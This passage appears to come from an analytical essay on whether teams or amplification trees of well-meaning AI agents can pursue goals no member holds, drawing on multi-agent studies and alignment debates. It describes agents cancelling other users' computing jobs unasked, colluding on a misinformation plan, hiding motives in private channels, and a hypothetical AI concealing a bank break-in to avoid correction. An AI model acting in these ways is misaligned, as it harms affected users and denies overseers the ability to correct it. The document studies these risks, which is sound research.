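An observer could also predict the sepsis results by supposing that the team wanted to save money. The scores alone aren't evidence against this, because a program that discharges more patients nearly always catches fewer cases. But saving money was one of the two aims in the instructions, so it would not be a divergent goal. Neglect also explains why teams whose members tested and repaired the program did nearly as well as single agents, which the supposed goal doesn't explain.

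Neglect explains the direction of the mistakes less well. An untested program could also treat too many people, which would raise its safety score, yet on average the teams' programs treated too few. Making discharge the expensive choice could reveal more. A team trying to save money would then treat nearly everyone, while a careless team would probably keep missing cases.

The team resembles a two-level tree, except that the manager did not have to combine the coders' replies into an answer. The coders' files ran together as one program. The root of a tree has to write the final answer itself, so it has at least one chance to notice that something is wrong. But the remedy that worked best, a safety lead, would be hard to use with meta-execution because the lead has to look at the work as a whole.

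### The consultants who stopped writing to objectors

The sepsis and news tasks came from an earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found the gap but did not test an explanation for it. The study also included ten tasks in which AI consultants advise a business. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had once achieved by discriminating against borrowers. On a seven-point ethics scale, proposals from a single copy of Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than proposals from a team. Single agents refused more often, and refusals earned full marks, but the difference was still 2.27 points without refusals.

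The transcripts contain something close to the message selection that Christiano and Wentworth worry about. Some consultants objected to a plan by email. Others, busy with their own assignments, ignored the objections and later stopped writing to the objectors. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mainly from colleagues who were willing to take part. This happened among a dozen or so agents, without the many levels that Wentworth's argument relies on.

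Even so, the proposals served the client's stated aim, which every consultant knew. The goal "help the client make money" predicts the proposals well, but the members had that goal too. In one run of the news task, a coder devised a plan that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it, even though it had written a more balanced method itself. An auditor could trace that result to the first coder's plan and the second coder's failure to object.

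Shen and colleagues found that the gap nearly closed with a newer model, Opus 4.5, in the consulting and sepsis tasks, but not in the news task. They found no consistent gap with GPT models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested four models newer than Opus 4.5, and three of them still had large gaps on the sepsis task, perhaps partly because the two studies organised their teams differently.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that several studies of aligned agents in misaligned groups never established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The researchers who studied these teams didn't establish this either. They compared the teams with one copy acting alone, which is a lower standard than a member that always tries to help.

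### One agent for each user

The members of an amplified tree all work, directly or indirectly, for one principal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user and have to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In 77 scenarios, it compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users. The table gives results for two Claude models when team members could message one another. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs. The other figures are percentages of the best possible result.

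| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for software changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

The teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In a fourth setting, where agents ordered meals or booked trips for a group, the agent placing the order often hadn't yet read a message containing another user's request. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Of these reruns, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers changed nothing. It is hard to think of one goal that would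 explain both the idle agents and the hasty orders, and the two failures also had different remedies.

The clinic is a better example of what may be a goal of the whole team. Its calendar was full, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving somebody's routine appointment. The agents often avoided this. Opus 5 agents tended to book the urgent patient for a later day, while Sonnet 5 agents suggested a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. The goal of keeping existing appointments in place predicts all of these responses, though nobody had given the agents that goal.

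But each agent was arranging its own patient's appointment, so each could have had this reluctance individually. When the researchers told every agent not to fob off urgent patients and to finish the booking before ending the call, among other things, success with Opus 5 rose to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. A habit shared by the copies explains this more simply than a team goal does. The experiment can't fully rule out a team goal, because the researchers didn't test whether the agents would find a new way to leave the calendar alone if the old way stopped working.

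Paliskara and colleagues deliberately gave the users competing requests, so the group could do badly even if nothing was wrong with the agents' intentions. Some GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without asking, several times per episode. The group as a whole usually scored higher in episodes with such interference.

Copies can also do badly together because they are too alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose which resource to request and had up to eight jobs to complete. With a model called Sol, groups completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.12 when every agent in a group also saw the same number in its instructions, but rose to 7.25 when each saw a different number. Across the whole experiment, the same numbers appeared equally often in both conditions,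 and the agents requested one of the resources, A, almost equally often (160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones). Groups with different numbers did better because their members' choices coincided less. An auditor who questioned the agents one at a time would have found almost no difference between the two conditions.

This experimental result supports Steiner's concern about identical members, though it is about coordination rather than passing on messages. It is also a reason to be careful about ascribing goals, because groups with shared numbers might look as if they were trying to hold something back when their members were only making the same choice at the same time.

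### Whether a group is more than its parts

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested more directly whether a group does something nobody could predict from its members individually. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. They can't communicate, don't know how many others there are and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to respond differently.

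One of Riedl's measures uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that knowing A provides about B. Let V be the group's error in a given round and Xₖ the guess of agent k. The measure is

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails at random, except that their choices either match in every round or never match. Let V be whether they match. Knowing V now provides one bit about V in the next round, but knowing either agent's choice provides nothing, so S is 1. Now suppose both agents always make the same choice as each other and never change it, and let V be that choice. Each agent's choice alone provides the whole bit, so S is 1 − 2 = −1. S is positive when V provides more information about its own next value than the agents' choices do when their separate contributions are added together.

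Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with three kinds of instructions. The typical score was above zero for all three, but the effect was small. About 3.5 per cent of groups had individually significant scores at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from a slight tendency across hundreds of groups. When Riedl gave the agents personalities and asked them to think about what the others might do, they settled into more distinct roles, and the guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error. The groups still did not hit the target significantly more often.

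None of this suggests a divergent goal, because the group was trying to hit the target and every agent was trying to help. A group can know or do more than its members can individually without having a different goal. For example, a tree that combines three files may correctly conclude that a tunnel is worth building, which no single reader knew. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that researchers should rely on measures like Riedl's before they call a group's behaviour emergent. That seems sensible, but an auditor with a positive score would still have to find out which goal, if any, the group's behaviour serves.

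### Models that call copies of themselves

The systems most like an amplified tree are those in which a model hands part of its question to other models. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a design in which the root model initially sees only a few facts about a long text, such as its length and how it begins. The root writes code that opens parts of the text and calls other models on them. It can pass on a passage without reading it, much like with Ought's pointers.

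Deeper trees sometimes did better. On a test that requires comparing many pairs of entries, the score rose from 44 with no subcalls to 58 with one level, 66 with two and 76 with three. On questions about computer code, the score rose from 58 to 66 with two levels but fell back to 58 with three. In these runs the root was GPT-5 and the subcalls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini, so the members were not all copies of one model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a setup closer to weak HCH, in which a model calls a fresh instance of itself that sees only the subquestion and returns only the answer.

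These experiments, like the puzzles of Gandhi and colleagues, measure only whether the answer is right, so a different aim would look like an error. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated part of Zhang and colleagues' work with two other models and found needless subcalls, long delays and badly formatted answers. Nothing suggests that such a system would find another way to make copies of itself if somebody limited its subcalls, so there is little reason to say that it wants more copies. Error would explain the bad formatting as well as the needless subcalls.

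Lost information can also look like a lack of interest. *Harness as a Language* (2026) compares two ways of delegating. In one run, agents handed the work on to a new agent 65 times in a row, passing along the whole history each time. A rival system that passed on less never ran a search the task called for in any of its runs, because important information had been lost between agents. An observer might have thought it was unwilling to search. However, the 65 handovers formed a single chain, kept on course by a complete history that the members of a tree normally don't have to read.

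### Emergent agency without a case study

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list emergent agency among the ways groups of AI systems could become dangerous. They follow Dennett in ascribing goals to a group. A termite may not have the goal of building a mound, for example, but that goal predicts a good deal about the colony. They also imagine moderation bots on a social network that gradually shift users' political opinions, although each bot is only trying to keep users engaged or filter out unwanted posts.

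The bots would be a clear case of a divergent goal, but they are hypothetical. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion speculative and say it is in the only risk-factor section without a case study. They mention simple robots that build structures together as termites do, but knew of no collective agent made up of advanced AI systems. The later language-model experiments described here don't provide an example either.

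*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) uses similar language, reporting "latent objective emergence" in debates between AI agents. An agent might support a position in public and explain in a private channel that it was protecting its reputation or its funding, although nobody had told it to care about either. However, this goal belongs to one agent. If it spread through a tree, members would hold it, so it would not be divergent, and an auditor could find it by questioning them.

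Jørgensen and colleagues suggest, as future work, applying their test for collective agents to groups of language models, perhaps together with measures of how strongly a single agent pursues a goal. One obstacle is probably the amount of computation. A single run of one scenario in *Worse Together* takes an Opus 5 team about 46 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Jørgensen and colleagues' voting simulation used 1,500 changes, and repeating the scenario under that many would take about 69 billion tokens. A deep tree would also need many more members than most of the *Worse Together* teams had.

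## Whether such a goal would make the tree misaligned

Suppose an auditor does find a tree that keeps making cities depend on it to run their trains, although every member means well. It may seem obvious that the tree is misaligned, but the verdict rests on three premises, and people have disputed or could dispute each of them:

1. A system is intent-aligned only if it is trying to do what its principal wants.
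2. A system is trying to achieve whatever goal best predicts what it does.
3. Some tree of well-meaning members is best predicted by a goal that no member holds and that the principal does not want.

If all three are true, that tree is not intent-aligned, although every member of it is.

### What the principal wants

Premise 1 is Christiano's definition, which is less strict than it looks. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* says the definition is *de dicto*, meaning that the assistant must aim at "whatever the principal wants", under that description. A *de re* reading would require it to aim at the particular thing the principal wants. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly thinks the principal prefers them to oranges is aligned on the first reading but not on the second.

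A tree could make the same kind of mistake. Perhaps it makes cities dependent because it wrongly believes they want to hand over their trains. The goal of dependence would then predict its answers only until a city said it wanted to run its own trains. Christiano adds that an aligned assistant also tries to find out what the principal wants when the principal would want it to, weighing how much the decision matters against how annoying the question would be. A tree could easily ask the transport department one question before recommending a thirty-year contract. The argument therefore works only if the goal still predicts the tree's answers after the city corrects the tree, which the auditor's definition of a divergent goal already requires.

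It is also unclear whether a whole tree can try to do anything. Wei Dai raised this with the example of a system that combines an imitation of a well-meaning person with a very capable question-answerer. The person carelessly asks something that sets the question-answerer searching for a harmful result. Shah thought the person had been incompetent, not badly motivated, and that the system as a whole didn't really have a single motivation. Christiano replied that, as far as "trying" is a useful idea, it applies to many agents as well as to one. He said the combined system is not aligned in situations where the person would ask such a question, but added that an incoherent system may be trying to do many things at once.

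Wei Dai pointed out that HCH can be incoherent, for example when members work on subgoals in ways that conflict. Premise 1 may not settle whether such a tree is misaligned. It can settle this for a tree with a divergent goal, because a single goal would poorly predict the answers of a tree that was pursuing several conflicting goals.

Some writers use "alignment" more broadly, for everything needed to make advanced AI turn out well. In that sense, a tree that reliably traps cities is misaligned whatever it is trying to do, and we don't need premise 2 to show it. But a tree that had merely read the wrong price list would also be misaligned, so we would need another word to distinguish the two cases.

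### Bottle caps and explicit objectives

Premise 2 is roughly Dennett's view, and the main alternative is to look at how the system works inside. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching.

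"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes two kinds of objective. A system's behavioural objective is the one a perfect observer would infer from what it does. If training has produced a system that searches, its mesa-objective is the one it uses in the search, and the two objectives may differ. On this account, the mistake in premise 2 is to treat a behavioural objective as a real one.

The bottle cap poses little problem for Dennett's view. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that its behavioural objective may be only to behave like a bottle cap, which is as uninformative as the lectern's wish to stay put. The cap also won't find another way to keep the water in if someone drills a hole in the bottle. Plants are a better test. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants aren't trying to achieve anything and only follow heuristics that evolution selected. Yet a bean shoot in a dark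 box will grow round a partition towards a hole, and a child who assumes it wants the light can predict where it will come out.

An auditor can look for explicit objectives more easily in a tree of copies than in a plant or a neural network, because they can read every message. This search gives different results for the trees in the earlier examples.

| What the tree does | Is there a search? | Where is the objective? |
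|---|---|---|
| Returns the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans | Yes, spread over 111 members | In the requests, so members have it as a local task |
| Filters plans by cost, breakdowns and complaints, and ends up hiding bad news | Yes | The three filters are in the requests, but hiding bad news is not |
| Passes on warnings that happen to bring cities back | Only repeated choices about what to pass on | In a slight preference that the copies share |
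| Runs a planning program, one symbol per member | Yes, if the program searches | In the program, which no member understands |

On a strict reading of the structural definition, the tree that hides bad news and the tree that brings cities back are not optimising for those results, because nothing in either tree represents them as an objective. The same will be true of most divergent goals. If a member reads a message that states a goal and acts on it, that member has the goal as a local task, so a goal can be both explicit and held by nobody only if the members carry it in a form they don't understand. Under the structural definition, the argument therefore still applies only to trees that run programs their members don't understand, which is the case that worried Yudkowsky.

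That restriction seems too tight. A city that can't run its own trains is just as badly off whether or not the tree wrote down an objective. Christiano was talking about what would happen in the world when he told Filan that misaligned systems would probably get what they want instead of what humans want. Hubinger and colleagues also say they are ultimately worried about optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to make a coherent objective likely, but admit that it may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

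Structure is still useful evidence. Hubinger and colleagues expect a system that searches to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar circumstances, because it works out each action from that objective. An auditor who found a program in the tree that scored plans by how dependent they made a city could therefore predict the tree's advice on airports or water supply, even if the tree had only advised on trains. If the auditor found only a slight preference for certain warnings, that pattern might well disappear when the subject changed.

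### A verdict that depends on the observer

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that intent alignment seems to depend on how people interpret an algorithm, not just on the algorithm itself. She gave the example of a program that infers people's wishes from their behaviour. If its assumptions about human behaviour are poor enough, it may infer entirely the wrong wishes. One observer could say that it is trying to help but is wrong about what people want, and another could say that it is optimising something unrelated. This is awkward for a safety property, which shouldn't depend on who assesses it.

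Shah largely accepted the point about interpretation, but thought the verdict would be fairly clear in most cases to someone with all the information. He also thought an interpretation could be good evidence about whether a system was safe. A defender of Dennett's view can go further, because the observer doesn't decide how well a goal predicts behavior.

Suppose one auditor says that the tree wants cities to be dependent, and another says that it wants to help but underrates the cities' own engineers. Once somebody gives the tree proof that the engineers are good, the first auditor still expects 90 per cent of cities to become dependent, and the second expects 10 per cent. A city that finds the two equally credible faces a 50 per cent risk of dependence, which may be reason enough to turn the tree down without deciding which auditor is right.

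If the auditors agreed about every possible city, they would disagree only about whether to call the tree aligned. That could still matter to a court, because there might be no definite answer to whether the tree complied with a law requiring AI systems to be intent-aligned. A rule that every city must be able to end its contract and run its own trains within a year would be easier to enforce.

### Trying to help, but badly

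Premise 3 is almost certainly true if it means only that such a tree is possible. A tree that can run any program can run one that traps cities, while each member carries out one step and believes it is helping. *Universality and security amplification* treats the matter as an important open question and warns that Christiano's two routes to an incorrigible group may not be the only ones.

But if the premise is about trees that people are likely to build, nobody has demonstrated a case. Shen and colleagues say that agents that have each had alignment training can act "in misaligned ways as a collective", but their teams were pursuing goals that the members had been given. The models of searches and spreading messages show how a divergent goal could arise, but they use invented numbers.

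Almost any bad behaviour by the tree can also be described as trying to help but doing it badly. Christiano's definition leaves a lot of room for this, because it allows moral and psychological errors as well as factual ones. Wei Dai asked him about an AI that usually infers its user's wishes correctly but fails to see that the user would object to simulating minds that suffer. Christiano considered this a moral error and not a failure of alignment. Wei Dai thought some errors must be so severe that nobody would still say the AI was trying to do what the user wanted, but did not know which ones.

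Christiano's answers depend more on what the system knows than on severity, which is probably the wrong place to draw the line. He calls it a failure of competence when an AI breaks into a bank to raise money because it doesn't realise that its user would mind. The AI is incorrigible, in his terms, if it keeps the break-in secret because it knows that the user would otherwise correct it.

A plan's sophistication doesn't settle whether the system is misaligned either. Kosoy argued that a well-meaning system with false beliefs could carry out an elaborate plan that was catastrophic for its user. Shah thought this would be quite surprising in a system trained to be corrigible. He added that if a system took an irreversible action that it could predict its user would forbid, it would not be corrigible, and one could hardly call it intent-aligned.

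An auditor can adapt Shah's point to a tree by asking the tree whether the transport department would sign the contract if it understood that it could never leave it. Suppose the tree answers no, but its plan still includes the contract and doesn't mention the problem. This would look like bad faith in a single person, but in a tree, the members who predicted the department's answer may never have been in touch with the members who wrote the plan. The auditor therefore has to include the prediction in the next request for a plan. If the new plan leaves out the contract, the planners hadn't known the department would object.

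If some other form of dependence takes its place, a defender of the tree can keep suggesting new mistakes, but each one makes the explanation longer. If there are eight equally plausible mistakes each time, naming one takes 3 bits. In the earlier calculation, the goal of dependence took 10 bits more to describe than "trying to help, with mistakes", but it needs no additions when dependence returns. Three failed corrections add 9 bits to the well-meaning explanation, and a fourth brings the total to 12, which makes the goal the simpler explanation if both fit the answers equally well. Repeatedly redefining "dependence" to fit new answers makes the explanation based on the goal longer in the same way.

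The explanation that the tree means well but makes mistakes may stop being useful even sooner. As long as it specifies a particular mistake, it predicts that correcting that mistake will change the tree's advice. Once its defenders can identify the mistake only after seeing the answer, it no longer predicts whether the tree will help the next city.

### Goals that the principal would welcome

A goal that no member holds need not be bad. Suppose each member leaves out whatever it can't check, and together these omissions favour plans that cities can easily undo. The tree recommends buses where they are easy to cancel and a short lease on trams elsewhere. If it keeps finding such plans when circumstances change, reversibility may be a divergent goal, and most cities would welcome it. Engineers who pair an actor with a critic also want the pair to have a goal that neither part has.

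Under meta-execution, helping the city may be a divergent goal, because members deep in the tree aim only to help whoever asked them. If the root handles the question and the answer as pointers without opening them, no member aims to help the city. That aim may still predict the tree's answers better than any other, and if it does, amplification is working as its designers hope.

Defenders of amplification therefore can't easily answer the argument by saying that a tree has no aims beyond those of its members. If that were true, a tree like this one could not be trying to help its principal, however good its advice was. A strict structural account has a similar problem, because no message has to mention the city's welfare. Defenders have better grounds for disputing premise 3, by arguing that the aims that arise in a well-organised tree will be ones the principal wants.

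### When a model learns to imitate the tree

Amplification doesn't stop with one tree. Let H be the person and A[n] the model after n rounds of training. One more round looks like this:

A[n] → Amplify(H, A[n]) → A[n+1]

The first arrow stands for amplification, in which H works with copies of A[n] as a tree, and the second for distillation. If the first model is aligned and both steps always preserve alignment, every later model is aligned too. Christiano told Wei Dai that he hoped to show this by induction, but that there was no automatic reason for amplification to preserve alignment.

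If a divergent goal is unwanted, aligned members can form a tree that is not aligned. Distillation can then pass the goal on to a new model. Suppose the training data contain the tree's answers to 1,000 questions. For 950 of them, the most helpful answer is also the one that does most to make a city dependent. For the other 50, the tree gives the answer that promotes dependence instead of the most helpful one. A model that had learned only to help would fail to match those 50. A model that had learned to help except when a different answer would do more to make a city dependent would match all 1,000, so training favours it. If the answers differed for only two or three questions, the new model might not learn this exception, and could turn out better aligned than the tree it imitates.

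The model could also match all 1,000 answers without having the goal. It might learn heuristics, such as recommending long contracts to medium-sized cities, or reproduce the tree's own steps in miniature. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty with an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects. To find out what the new model had learned, an auditor would need to test it on cities where a long contract does not create dependence but something else does.

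Better training would not necessarily help. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between inner alignment problems, where a model learns a different objective from the one it was trained on, and outer alignment problems, where the training objective differs from what the developers intended. A model that faithfully learns the tree's goal has no inner alignment problem. The fault is in the answers it was trained to match, and imitating them more exactly would only reproduce that fault more reliably.

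Once A[n+1] has the goal, the next tree has members that hold it, so the goal is no longer divergent there. The inductive argument then gives no assurance that later models will be aligned, although they may still be. The goal also becomes harder to remove. While it belonged only to the tree, the developers might have removed it by reorganising the members, for instance by making the root check every plan as a whole. Now each copy has the goal however the copies are arranged, and several may work towards it together. The new model may also answer a question in one go, without producing the messages that the auditor used to read.

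A single copy is much easier for the auditor to test than a tree. But the results would look like a bias that all the copies share, and someone who had seen only the new model might blame the person it was first trained to imitate. To trace the goal to the way an earlier tree combined its answers, the auditor would need that tree's records and a copy of its model. Testing each tree before distilling it would be even better.

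*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* doubts that alignment is a property a model has and can pass on. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence which messages people send or receive, and an agent that moves boxes is aligned as long as it can't look more than sixteen moves ahead. On this view, we should ask whether A[n+1] will be aligned on the new tasks people give it. Christiano similarly remarks that the person and the question-answerer are misaligned only in certain situations. A tree that draws up train timetables and slightly prefers advice that makes cities return for more may cost them a few consulting fees. If a model learns that preference and is then given control of the signals, it could leave a city unable to run a train without it. Testing the tree only on timetables could therefore miss the harm that the next model might do.
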